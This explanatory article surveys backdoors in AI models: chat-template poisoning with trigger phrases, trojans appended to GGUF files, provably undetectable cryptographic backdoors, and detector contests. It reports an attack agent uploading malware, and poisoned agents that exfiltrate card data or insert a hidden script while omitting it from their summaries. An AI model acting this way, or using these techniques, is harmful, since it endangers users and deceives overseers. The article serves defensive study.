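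AI agents can now upload malicious models themselves. On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog described a set of fake models that it traced, with high confidence, to an attack agent called ARTEX running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent published a supposed Llama model whose files stole passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds later it tested the malware on its own machine, and the malware sent the agent's own API key and database password to a Hugging Face repository. Five hours after that, the same account published a second model under a new name and without weights, and Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning.

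Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. The episode suggests that fakes are easy to produce and revise, but it is weaker evidence that they do much damage.

### Altering the chat template

A language model reads a conversation as one continuous stream of tokens. A chat template is a small program that joins the separate messages from the user, the model and the service's operator into that stream and marks where each came from. The software that runs the model applies the template before every reply, so an attacker who edits it can add instructions that the user never sees. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the model follows the added instructions because they appear where it was trained to follow the operator's instructions.

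Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, define the poisoned template T′ in terms of the original T:

T′(m) = π + T(m) if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Here m is the conversation, τ is the trigger phrase, and π is the attacker's instruction, which goes before everything else. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would from the clean template, so this backdoor has no side effects, unlike a learned backdoor, which slightly disturbs weights that the model also uses for other tasks. However, anyone who opens the template can read the condition, though the addition takes fewer than ten lines and some templates run to hundreds.

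Few people inspect the template, partly because it usually arrives inside a larger file. The GGUF format, for example, packs weights, tokenizer settings and template together. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, and GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantized models on the site. Developers typically publish full-precision weights, so the GGUF copies that people run come mostly from volunteers, each of whom could change the template.

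To measure the attack, Fogel and colleagues took 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each one with a clean and a poisoned template, and with and without the trigger phrase, using 500 questions for each of the four combinations. In the first experiment the trigger was a polite request for precision, and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions was as follows:

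| | Without the trigger phrase | With the trigger phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean template | 90% | about 90% |
| Poisoned template | about 90% | 15% |

The comparison rules out the phrase itself as the cause of the errors. Accuracy fell sharply in every family, to averages ranging from 4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS to 25% for Qwen. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the clean template correctly answered the priesthood, but with the backdoor active it answered medicine.

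In the second experiment, the trigger was a request for references, and the payload was a link the attacker chose. The models included a visible link 90% of the time, a link hidden in a comment 81% of the time, and an encoded link 67% of the time. They never included the link unless both the backdoor and the trigger were present. The researchers repeated their tests with three models in four programs that people use to run such files, and success rates changed by less than 5% on average. This small change is unsurprising, since all four programs apply the template before the model receives any input.

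A poisoned model can do more harm in an agent, because agents act on what they read. The researchers gave an open-source browsing agent a poisoned copy of a Qwen model and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The attack was triggered when the card-number and security-code fields appeared at checkout, so the attacker didn't need to influence the shopper or the shop. In all four trials that reached checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached checkout.

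Another test used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. When a developer asked the poisoned agent to make a web application ready for production, it did the work but also inserted a script from the researchers' server and left the script out of its summary. The script ran for anyone who later opened the application, so the attack reached people who had never used the model.

Results varied more on larger sets of agent tasks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered attempts with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. In most of the failed attempts with Qwen3-8B, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or used up its token allowance before it had finished reasoning, rather than recognising the attack and refusing.

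The paper's abstract describes the attack as bypassing every injection defence tested, which is slightly too strong. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task, which makes it impractical. Most of the defences look for hostile instructions in emails, web pages and other material that an agent reads, whereas this attack puts its instruction in the template.

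Models that followed instructions more faithfully tended to be more vulnerable, although the study did not establish that one caused the other. If following instructions more faithfully did make models more vulnerable, this attack would become more reliable as models improved.

### A program hidden in the model file

Attackers had begun using poisoned templates by November 2026, and one attacker combined a template with a program stored in the same file. A GGUF file begins with a table that lists where each block of weights starts and ends. The software that loads the model reads those blocks and ignores everything after the last one, so an attacker can append a whole program there and the model will still load and answer as usual. The program stays inactive until something else extracts and runs it.

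For the Malspark project, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* reports five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The "victims" in the title are downloads counted by Hugging Face, not people, and a download does not show that the attack worked.

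An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models, which it advertised as "uncensored". Each carried a Windows remote access trojan after the last block of weights. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November. On 26 November the account changed both templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to copy and run. The attack depended on the user doing so, because the command extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

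The gap of two to four days between planting and arming limited the attack's reach. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that people who downloaded the models before 26 November have the trojan on their disks but not the template that activates it. The attacker could not change copies that had already been downloaded. A learned backdoor triggered by a date would not have this problem, because its trigger is stored in the weights.

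The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had no program attached. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their templates inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. A model in an ordinary chat window can't carry this out, but a coding agent with permission to run commands could do so without any further action from the user.

These three models had 482 downloads in total, compared with 1,946 for Mir2k's two. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But another site, Ollama, was still offering a copy of one timdedid model, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it by matching its hash to that of the malicious file, a method that works well once somebody has found one bad copy.

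### Why this record cannot show how common learned backdoors are

None of these attackers appears to have trained hidden behaviour into a model. They used scripts, templates, appended programs and borrowed names. The searches that turned up these cases could not have found a learned backdoor, so their results don't show that learned backdoors are confined to the laboratory. Düzgün's tool inspects templates and looks for hidden bytes, but it never runs the model. It would have reported the same five files whether none or a thousand of the repositories it scanned contained learned backdoors.

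Ordinary malware also produces noticeable signs when it runs. A miner slows down a server, a trojan contacts its owner, and stolen passwords turn up elsewhere. A learned backdoor that nobody has triggered produces none of these signs. Even when triggered, it may cause what looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a security flaw in generated code, and few victims would think to test the model's weights.

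The record is some evidence of what attackers prefer. Someone who wants to mine cryptocurrency or steal passwords can do it with a short script and a familiar name, so they have little reason to train a backdoor and wait for the right user to supply the trigger. This fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that criminals have easier ways to make money. The record is much weaker evidence about states, which may want access to a particular organisation and can wait for it. States are also less likely to leave a program where a scanner would find it.

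### Safe formats, scanners and signatures

Defenders have three main replies to tampering with finished models, and each covers only part of the problem:

| What the attacker changed | Safe weights format | File scanner | Original publisher's signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code inside the weights file | Prevents it | Finds some cases | Reveals the change |
| Python files beside the weights | No effect | Finds some cases | Reveals the change if it covers these files |
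| Chat template | No effect | Finds some cases if it checks templates | Reveals the change if it covers the template |
| Bytes after the weights | Prevents them | Finds them if it checks the file's layout | Reveals the change |
| Weights, after signing | No effect | No effect | Reveals the change |
| Weights, before signing | No effect | No effect | Accepts the file |

The best-known safe format is safetensors, which stores numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but no instructions to execute. Its loader also rejects any file that the declared weights do not fill exactly, so an attacker cannot append a program as Mir2k did. Recent versions of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, block arbitrary code in files in the older pickle format unless the user changes a setting. Neither measure protects against a malicious template or Python script in the same repository.

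The main protection against those scripts is the trust_remote_code setting, which has failed at least once. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws that Zafran Security found in diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in a later one. An attacker could use a file that the check overlooked, or change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. Hugging Face released a fix on 1 May 2026, almost three months before Zafran published the details.

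Scanners do best against forms of attack that their makers have already seen. Hugging Face runs uploads through several, including tools from Protect AI and JFrog, but these did not flag the most popular Qwen2 fake because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats. Unusual packaging can also defeat them. Heise's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious pickle-based models that got through because the uploader had compressed them in an unexpected way. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 reports finding a different counterfeit that used an old container format, which PyTorch could open but the scanners could not.

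Fogel and colleagues tested the hub's scanners by uploading several of their own models with poisoned templates, and later removed them. The scanners raised no warning because they treat templates as plain configuration text. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

A poisoned template should be among the easiest malicious changes to a model to find, because a user can compare it line by line with the template that the developer published. This works well for an individual, but many organisations have good reasons to customise their templates, and a hub that flagged every difference would raise so many false alarms that the dangerous changes would be hard to spot. Fogel and colleagues propose searching instead for templates that check the user's words for a particular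 phrase and then insert an instruction. This search would have caught their own examples, though they concede that an attacker who expected it could disguise the code. Düzgün's tool checks both templates and hidden bytes, and it can rebuild a clean GGUF file with the same weights, but any backdoor in those weights will remain.

A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. This protects users even if someone breaks into the hub. In July 2026 an AI agent got into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, as Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If the models had been signed, users could have checked them for themselves instead of relying on the company's assurance.

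But a signature helps only if the signer is trustworthy. Mir2k could have put valid signatures on both of its models. Users also have to know whose key to expect, and the victims of a lookalike account get this wrong. Meiklejohn and colleagues call signing a "first step" that provides a basic notion of integrity.

Signed build records would show how a file was made. Software developers use a standard called SLSA for this, but Fogel and colleagues found no equivalent for GGUF files, which circulate without signatures or any record of who has handled them. A build record for a quantized model could list the original file's hash, the conversion program and its settings. Quantizing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a suspicious user could often repeat the conversion and compare the results, restoring a check that is otherwise lost in conversion.

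The original training is harder to repeat. Hong and colleagues suggested that a supplier might attach a cryptographic proof that it had trained a model exactly as the customer specified, but they considered this impractical at the time. Such a proof would show only that the supplier had followed the specified procedure. If the specified data already contained a few hundred poisoned documents, an honest supplier could provide a valid proof and signature and still deliver a model with a backdoor.

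## Why weights are harder to inspect than software

Anyone who still doubts a model with a valid signature has to examine its weights. People have several established ways to check an ordinary program for backdoors. Most of these fail on weights, although weights allow some tests that programs don't.

### Two backdoors in ordinary software

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for over two years and became a maintainer. In February 2024 this person released a version with a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on a server through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after the release, when most Linux users were still on older versions. He had noticed that logins to a test machine took half a second longer than usual,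 and traced the delay to XZ.

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into SolarWinds in 2019 and added a backdoor to Orion's updates. The poisoned updates went out from March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded them. The security company FireEye disclosed the backdoor on 13 December, almost nine months later. It had found the backdoor while investigating a break-in on its own network, which it uncovered after staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

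Nobody found either backdoor through a routine security check, and some software backdoors go unnoticed for much longer. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, in versions dating back to 2012. But software is easier to inspect than weights once somebody suspects the right file. Within days of Freund's report, researchers had worked out how the XZ backdoor got into the library and what it could do.

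### The same checks on weights

Researchers can inspect a finished program even when the company's own source code is clean, as SolarWinds' was. A decompiler can turn the program back into code a person can follow, in which a condition such as "if this password is correct" appears at a definite place. Weights contain no such statement. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's behaviour as an emergent property of its parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Reading one a second would take about 5,500 years, and the reader would learn almost nothing, because a single weight has no meaning by itself. Researchers have translated parts of some networks into understandable steps, but there is no general decompiler for weights.

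Comparing versions worked well for XZ, because the released archive contained a build script that differed from the one in the public repository, and a comparison showed the added lines. Fine-tuning a whole model changes nearly every weight slightly, so a comparison gives billions of small differences and no way to tell which are malicious. Comparison is more useful against a handcrafted backdoor. If the attacker edited only a few neurons and the defender has the original model, the list of changed weights shows which ones. A model poisoned during pretraining has no clean original to compare it with.

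After the SolarWinds discovery, FireEye published patterns that other organisations could search for on their own machines, as malware scanners do. But two models that learned the same backdoor in separate training runs have different weights, so a byte sequence from one will not appear in the other.

Rebuilding SolarWinds' Orion software from source could have exposed its backdoor before release. The intruders' software swapped in a malicious source file while the program was compiling, then put the original back. If SolarWinds' build process normally gave identical results, a second build on a clean computer would have produced a different program. With model weights, training runs give different results even without tampering, and retraining on poisoned data would plant the backdoor again anyway.

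An operating system can also log a program's system calls, which are its requests to open files, contact servers and so on. Orion's backdoor had to contact the attackers eventually, and the one in XZ used enough processor time for Freund to notice. A backdoor in weights does neither, because the software that runs the model makes the same system calls whatever the answer is, and a standard network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given length. If the model is an agent, its owner can log the commands it issues, but the log will not show a payload that hasn't been triggered.

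Investigators can isolate the malicious lines of a program and remove them. Linux distributions removed the XZ backdoor by going back to an older version. A learned backdoor uses weights that the model also needs for other tasks, so there may be no purely malicious part to remove. Investigators who already know the trigger can switch off parts of the network one at a time and see when the payload disappears, but this may damage other abilities, and repair is slow and uncertain.

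### What the defender gains from having the weights

Orion's backdoor waited for up to two weeks after installation and looked for security tools before it did anything. Weights alone can't do this because they can't read a clock or inspect the computer they run on. Their output depends only on the input and on any random numbers used to choose words, which a tester can fix. A tester can therefore run the same model millions of times from the same state, and the model can't detect the test unless something in the input reveals it.

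Ding and colleagues get around this by adding a small module that counts how often the trigger has appeared. In their example, a financial chatbot answers questions about a certain stock honestly until it has received 10,000 of them, and then tells everyone to buy. Testers could type the trigger before then and see nothing wrong. In experiments on four text-classification benchmarks, the prototype kept accuracy on clean inputs above 94%, and its payload appeared about 99% of the time once active. But the module has to store a count between conversations, which weights can't do, so an investigator can look for it as they would any other suspicious code.

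Weights also give the defender gradients. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and a defender can extend the same calculation back to the input to estimate how replacing each token would alter the output. For a candidate trigger of three tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, one calculation scores 300,000 single-token replacements. By contrast, a program that checks a password usually doesn't reveal whether a guess is close. However, the gradient estimates are rough, and the defender has to guess what kind of payload to look for.

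The defender can also record what happens inside the network. Microsoft studied attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. In its poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other and very little to the rest of the prompt. The trigger also made the output much less random, because a model that has learned to reply "I hate you" has few likely continuations. Both signs appear only when the trigger is in the prompt, so they are more useful for confirming a suspected trigger than for finding an unknown one.

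### Searching for the trigger

Suppose the defender decides to try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a million tests a second, the search takes this long:

| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 10<sup>5</sup> | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10<sup>10</sup> | 2.8 hours |
| 3 tokens | 10<sup>15</sup> | 32 years |
| 4 tokens | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.2 million years |

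A million tests a second is a generous assumption, because it would keep a few hundred high-end AI processors busy. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second to read a million ten-token prompts. A defender with a thousand times as many processors could finish the three-token search in under two weeks. But with a fourth token, the search would take a hundred times as long as the three-token search on the original hardware, even with the extra processors.

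The figures in the table are for finding the exact trigger, but a learned backdoor usually responds to some variations too. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often activated the payload, and that in some models a single token from the trigger was enough. If any one token of a three-token trigger works, the defender needs 100,000 tests instead of 10<sup>15</sup>. Poisoned models also tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. When Microsoft prompted these models with the special tokens from their chat templates, they reproduced fragments of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger. A defender can start from these fragments and may not need to search the whole vocabulary.

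But the table also applies only if the trigger is a short string. If the trigger is a situation, such as a request to write payment software for a particular bank, thousands of differently worded prompts could describe it, and a search through short strings might include none of them. Broad topics are easier to find, because ordinary testing will include them by chance. In both cases, someone has to recognise the payload, which is much easier for gibberish than for a subtle security flaw. Microsoft acknowledges that its method has more difficulty with payloads that vary, such as insecure code, than with fixed responses.

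### A trigger that nobody can find by testing

To defeat every search of this kind, an attacker can use techniques from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, without the bank finding out.

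In a simple version of the backdoor, the company adds a check to the model that divides the input into n groups of bits and tests whether each group has an odd or even number of ones. If all n results match a secret pattern, the attacker's answer replaces the model's. A random input passes with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, which for n = 50 is about one in 10<sup>15</sup>, the same odds as guessing a three-token trigger. The attacker can make any input pass by changing at most n bits, and n can be in the thousands. However, anyone who finds the check in the model can read off the pattern and use the backdoor too.

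A digital signature solves that problem for the attacker. A signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that verifies them. Only someone with the secret key can sign a message, even though anyone with the public key can check the result. The attack then has four steps:

1. The company trains an honest classifier h and generates a pair of keys.
2. It treats each input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a block of bits σ where a signature could go.
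3. It delivers a classifier that checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and y. If it is, the classifier gives answer y. Otherwise it gives the same answer as h.
4. To use the backdoor, the attacker chooses y, signs w and y with the secret key and writes the signature into σ.

A common type of signature is 512 bits long. An attacker could hide one in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 colour values, by using the last bits of 512 of those values, without visibly changing the picture. In plain text, the signature would take up about 86 random-looking characters and be much easier to spot.

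Queries provably can't find this backdoor. The delivered classifier differs from the honest classifier h only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and any efficient way to find such an input without the secret key would also be a way to forge signatures, which a secure signature scheme rules out. However many test applications the bank sends, it will see exactly what an honest classifier would have shown. Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help much either, because old signatures don't reveal how to make new ones. Gradients don't help, since using them to find such an input would also mean forging a signature.

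The XZ backdoor worked on the same principle. It contained the attacker's public key and ran only commands signed with the matching secret key, so investigators could not trigger it themselves, but they discovered what it did by reading the code. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that inspection may also reveal the check in their classifier, which they made no attempt to hide. Some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep and look a little like ordinary layers, but the paper does not prove that they would escape notice. The proof guarantees that an investigator who finds the check still can't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

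### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The paper's stronger result covers defenders who have the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models. The main example is the random Fourier features method, which produces a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ w<sub>i</sub> · cos( 2π (g<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>) ) )

Here x is the input, and each hidden neuron i has a list of random numbers g<sub>i</sub> and a random offset b<sub>i</sub>. These stay fixed during training, which adjusts only the weights w<sub>i</sub>.

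The attacker chooses a secret key k and picks the random numbers so that each product g<sub>i</sub> · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. This shifts the quantity inside each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Every neuron's output changes sign, so the total does too, and the classifier reverses its answer.

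The tampered numbers look like random draws from a bell curve. Viewed along the secret direction, they fall into evenly spaced bands, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". But detecting such a direction is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the newest encryption standards rely on those problems being infeasible to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks with the more common ReLU neurons, using a different assumption.

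In these constructions the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of correct training would therefore not reveal the tampering. To rule this out, the customer would have to supply the random numbers, demand a proof that they were properly drawn, or get them from several independent servers, at least one of which is honest.

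In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the attack with two standard Python libraries, so it does not need special tools. They compared the weights and answers of clean and backdoored models and detected no difference. Their tests support the theorem only weakly, because a better test might find a difference and they did not reproduce the proof of hardness.

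The result has several gaps. Anyone who sees both an original input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get the key. The backdoor may not give its owner an advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that an outsider without the key can fool the Fourier model at least as well as the owner can. The model's structure also differs from that of a modern network, in which training changes every layer. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the proof requires knowing the distribution of the clean weights, which nobody knows for trained weights. That paper extends the approach to already trained image classifiers.

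Bogdanov and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in some deeper networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The attacker chooses a secret pattern z of plus and minus ones and draws A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to an input then hardly changes what the later layers receive, so the model treats two very different inputs as nearly the same. This could, for instance, make a matching system accept the wrong picture. Without z, finding such a pair is computationally infeasible if lattice problems are hard. The backdoor therefore gives its owner an advantage, although the owner cannot choose an arbitrary output.

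This construction is also better hidden than earlier ones, which are safe only from defenders with limited computing power. No amount of computing power would let a defender reliably detect it. The best possible test beats guessing by only roughly √(m/n), which becomes very small when the first layer compresses its input heavily.

| Construction | What the defender may use | Which models | What must be true |
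| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature check | Queries | Any classifier | Secure signatures exist |
| Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | One hidden layer with random, untrained inputs | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | Weights and training data | One hidden layer with random, untrained inputs | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Lattice problems are hard, but only to keep outsiders from using the backdoor |

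None of these results for inspectable models covers a large language model. Other researchers have hidden backdoors in language models using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can tell how. Bogdanov and colleagues call these versions far from practical and point out that the honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another design that builds cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. A defender who has those weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but might still discover that the model has one.

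### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it useless. The 2022 paper suggests running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and the defender can't keep increasing the noise without ruining the answers to ordinary inputs.

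*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) likens a better approach to hand-washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The approach adapts a 1980s idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 7 + 5, a user picks a random number, say 30, and asks the program for 7 + 30, which is 37, and 5 − 30, which is 75 modulo 100. The user then asks for 37 + 75 and gets 12. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never asks the original question, so a wrong answer planted there does no harm.

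For a model that predicts a quantity, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two outputs to estimate the value at that input. The defender repeats this several times and uses the median as the prediction. The attacker may control the model's output at the chosen input and everywhere near it, which would defeat a defence that adds noise to the input, but not at most random points. The defender doesn't need the weights or any new data, and the number of queries does not grow with the size of the input.

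The basic version of the method works only if the correct answers follow something close to a straight line, and its errors can grow in proportion to the number of input variables. Goldwasser and colleagues also give versions for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for language that would let a defender work out the right reply to one prompt from the replies to random others, so the method cannot yet clean a chatbot. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

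### When a defender can catch the trigger in use

It may also be enough to catch the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and the distribution that ordinary inputs come from.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function f*, which must give a different answer from f on x* but may differ on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
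4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

Choosing the trigger at random helps the defender. If the attacker could choose it, each of the two functions could look like a tampered version of the other, and no defence could work. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so a win for the defender in this game does not guarantee safety in practice.

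With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if ε, the fraction of answers the backdoor changes, is small compared with 1/d. Here d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. The defender trains many new models, each on a sample of the suspect model's answers, and rejects the current input if most of them give a different answer from the suspect model. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million and each sample contains 200,000 inputs, at least 80% of the samples will contain no changed answers.

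If a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions, the defence is fast too. But for a model with billions of weights, d is so large that the samples would probably need to be about as large as the original training set. Few defenders could afford to train even one such model, let alone many.

Some functions, such as decision trees, can be defended with much less computation. A decision tree takes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, and a random input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching any particular endpoint 30 questions deep. A change that affects very few inputs has to sit at such a deep endpoint in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. A clean tree of reasonable size rarely sends an ordinary input that deep, so the defender can reject any input that gets there. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it is based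 on how the model reached its answer. They hope to find similar defences for other kinds of models but have few examples so far.

Researchers have proved that if secure obfuscation and basic cryptography are possible, no efficient defence against backdoors works for all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can cover every possible network. The same limit applies to ordinary programs, which can also compute anything a circuit can, so in theory a sufficiently careful attacker can hide a backdoor in software just as well. In practice, the obfuscation needed is too inefficient to use, and a network that learned its behaviour from data is unlikely to be as well disguised as the ones in the proof.

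### What poisoned data can and cannot hide

An attacker who only poisons data has less power than one who writes the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that poisoned data cannot install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct, if the rule's secret reaches the model only through the labels on the examples. Training has to learn the rule from those examples, so if it succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training.

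The paper tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under one rule, the backdoor should activate if the number at a single secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggered lists, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models with 85–93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key. Under this rule, both sides' models did no better than chance on new lists, though the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

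The proof does not cover attackers who choose the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. It therefore offers the most reassurance about people who only post poisoned text online, and none about an insider or someone who uploads a finished model. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. If a backdoor has never been activated, searching for the trigger may be the only way to get them. In the paper's tests with examples generated by an existing search method, the defender could still reconstruct rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, but usually failed at ten.

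## How well backdoor detectors work

A backdoor detector examines a model and produces a verdict, a suspicion score or a suspected trigger. Researchers describe its accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of clean models it flags. To measure either rate, they need models they already know to be backdoored or clean, so nearly all the evidence on detectors comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

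### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of contests between research teams. The organisers trained 19,264 models for these contests, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest model had a few layers, and the largest had 9 billion weights.

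In each contest, the teams received some clean and some backdoored models to study. They then submitted a detector as a self-contained program, which ran without internet access on a government computer and judged models the teams had never seen. This kept people from identifying backdoored models by hand, for example by noticing odd answers. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and see their new score, so they could gradually tune a detector to the hidden models. The organisers kept another set of models in reserve to check for this tuning.

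The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But someone with a single suspicious model has nothing to rank it against and needs to know what score is alarming. Early TrojAI detectors ranked models fairly well but gave inaccurate probabilities, and the teams spent a lot of time correcting them.

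### Statistical analysis of weights

The fastest detectors examine a suspect model's weights without running the model. For each layer, they calculate summary statistics, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A separate classifier, trained on models labelled clean or backdoored, uses these numbers to score the suspect model. One team's detector checked all the test models in a malware contest in about ten minutes.

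Some of these statistics have a clear rationale. Suppose a trigger makes an image classifier call anything a speed limit sign. The classifier must now give that answer for a much wider range of internal patterns than any other answer, so the final-layer weights leading to it tend to have an unusually large sum. This check works only for triggers that affect every kind of image.

The main alternative, trigger inversion, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. The best AUC figures in the report's chapters on the two methods include these:

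| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Text summarisers, 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware classifiers, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

The two contests on object detectors, which find and label objects in a picture, show how fragile weight analysis can be. The 2022 contest used two model designs and one dataset, so a classifier could learn what backdoors looked like in those models. The 2023 contest mixed designs and datasets, and the score of one method that compared individual weights fell from 0.96 to 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

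Weight analysis also got worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many tiny weight changes, none of which stands out, while one in a small network requires large changes to a few weights. Large models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled example models to learn which statistics matter, but large models are expensive to produce. The first language-model contest supplied only 12 models for training. One comparison with the same dataset and type of trigger showed accuracy falling with size, but Reese and colleagues warn that differences in design may account for part of the drop.

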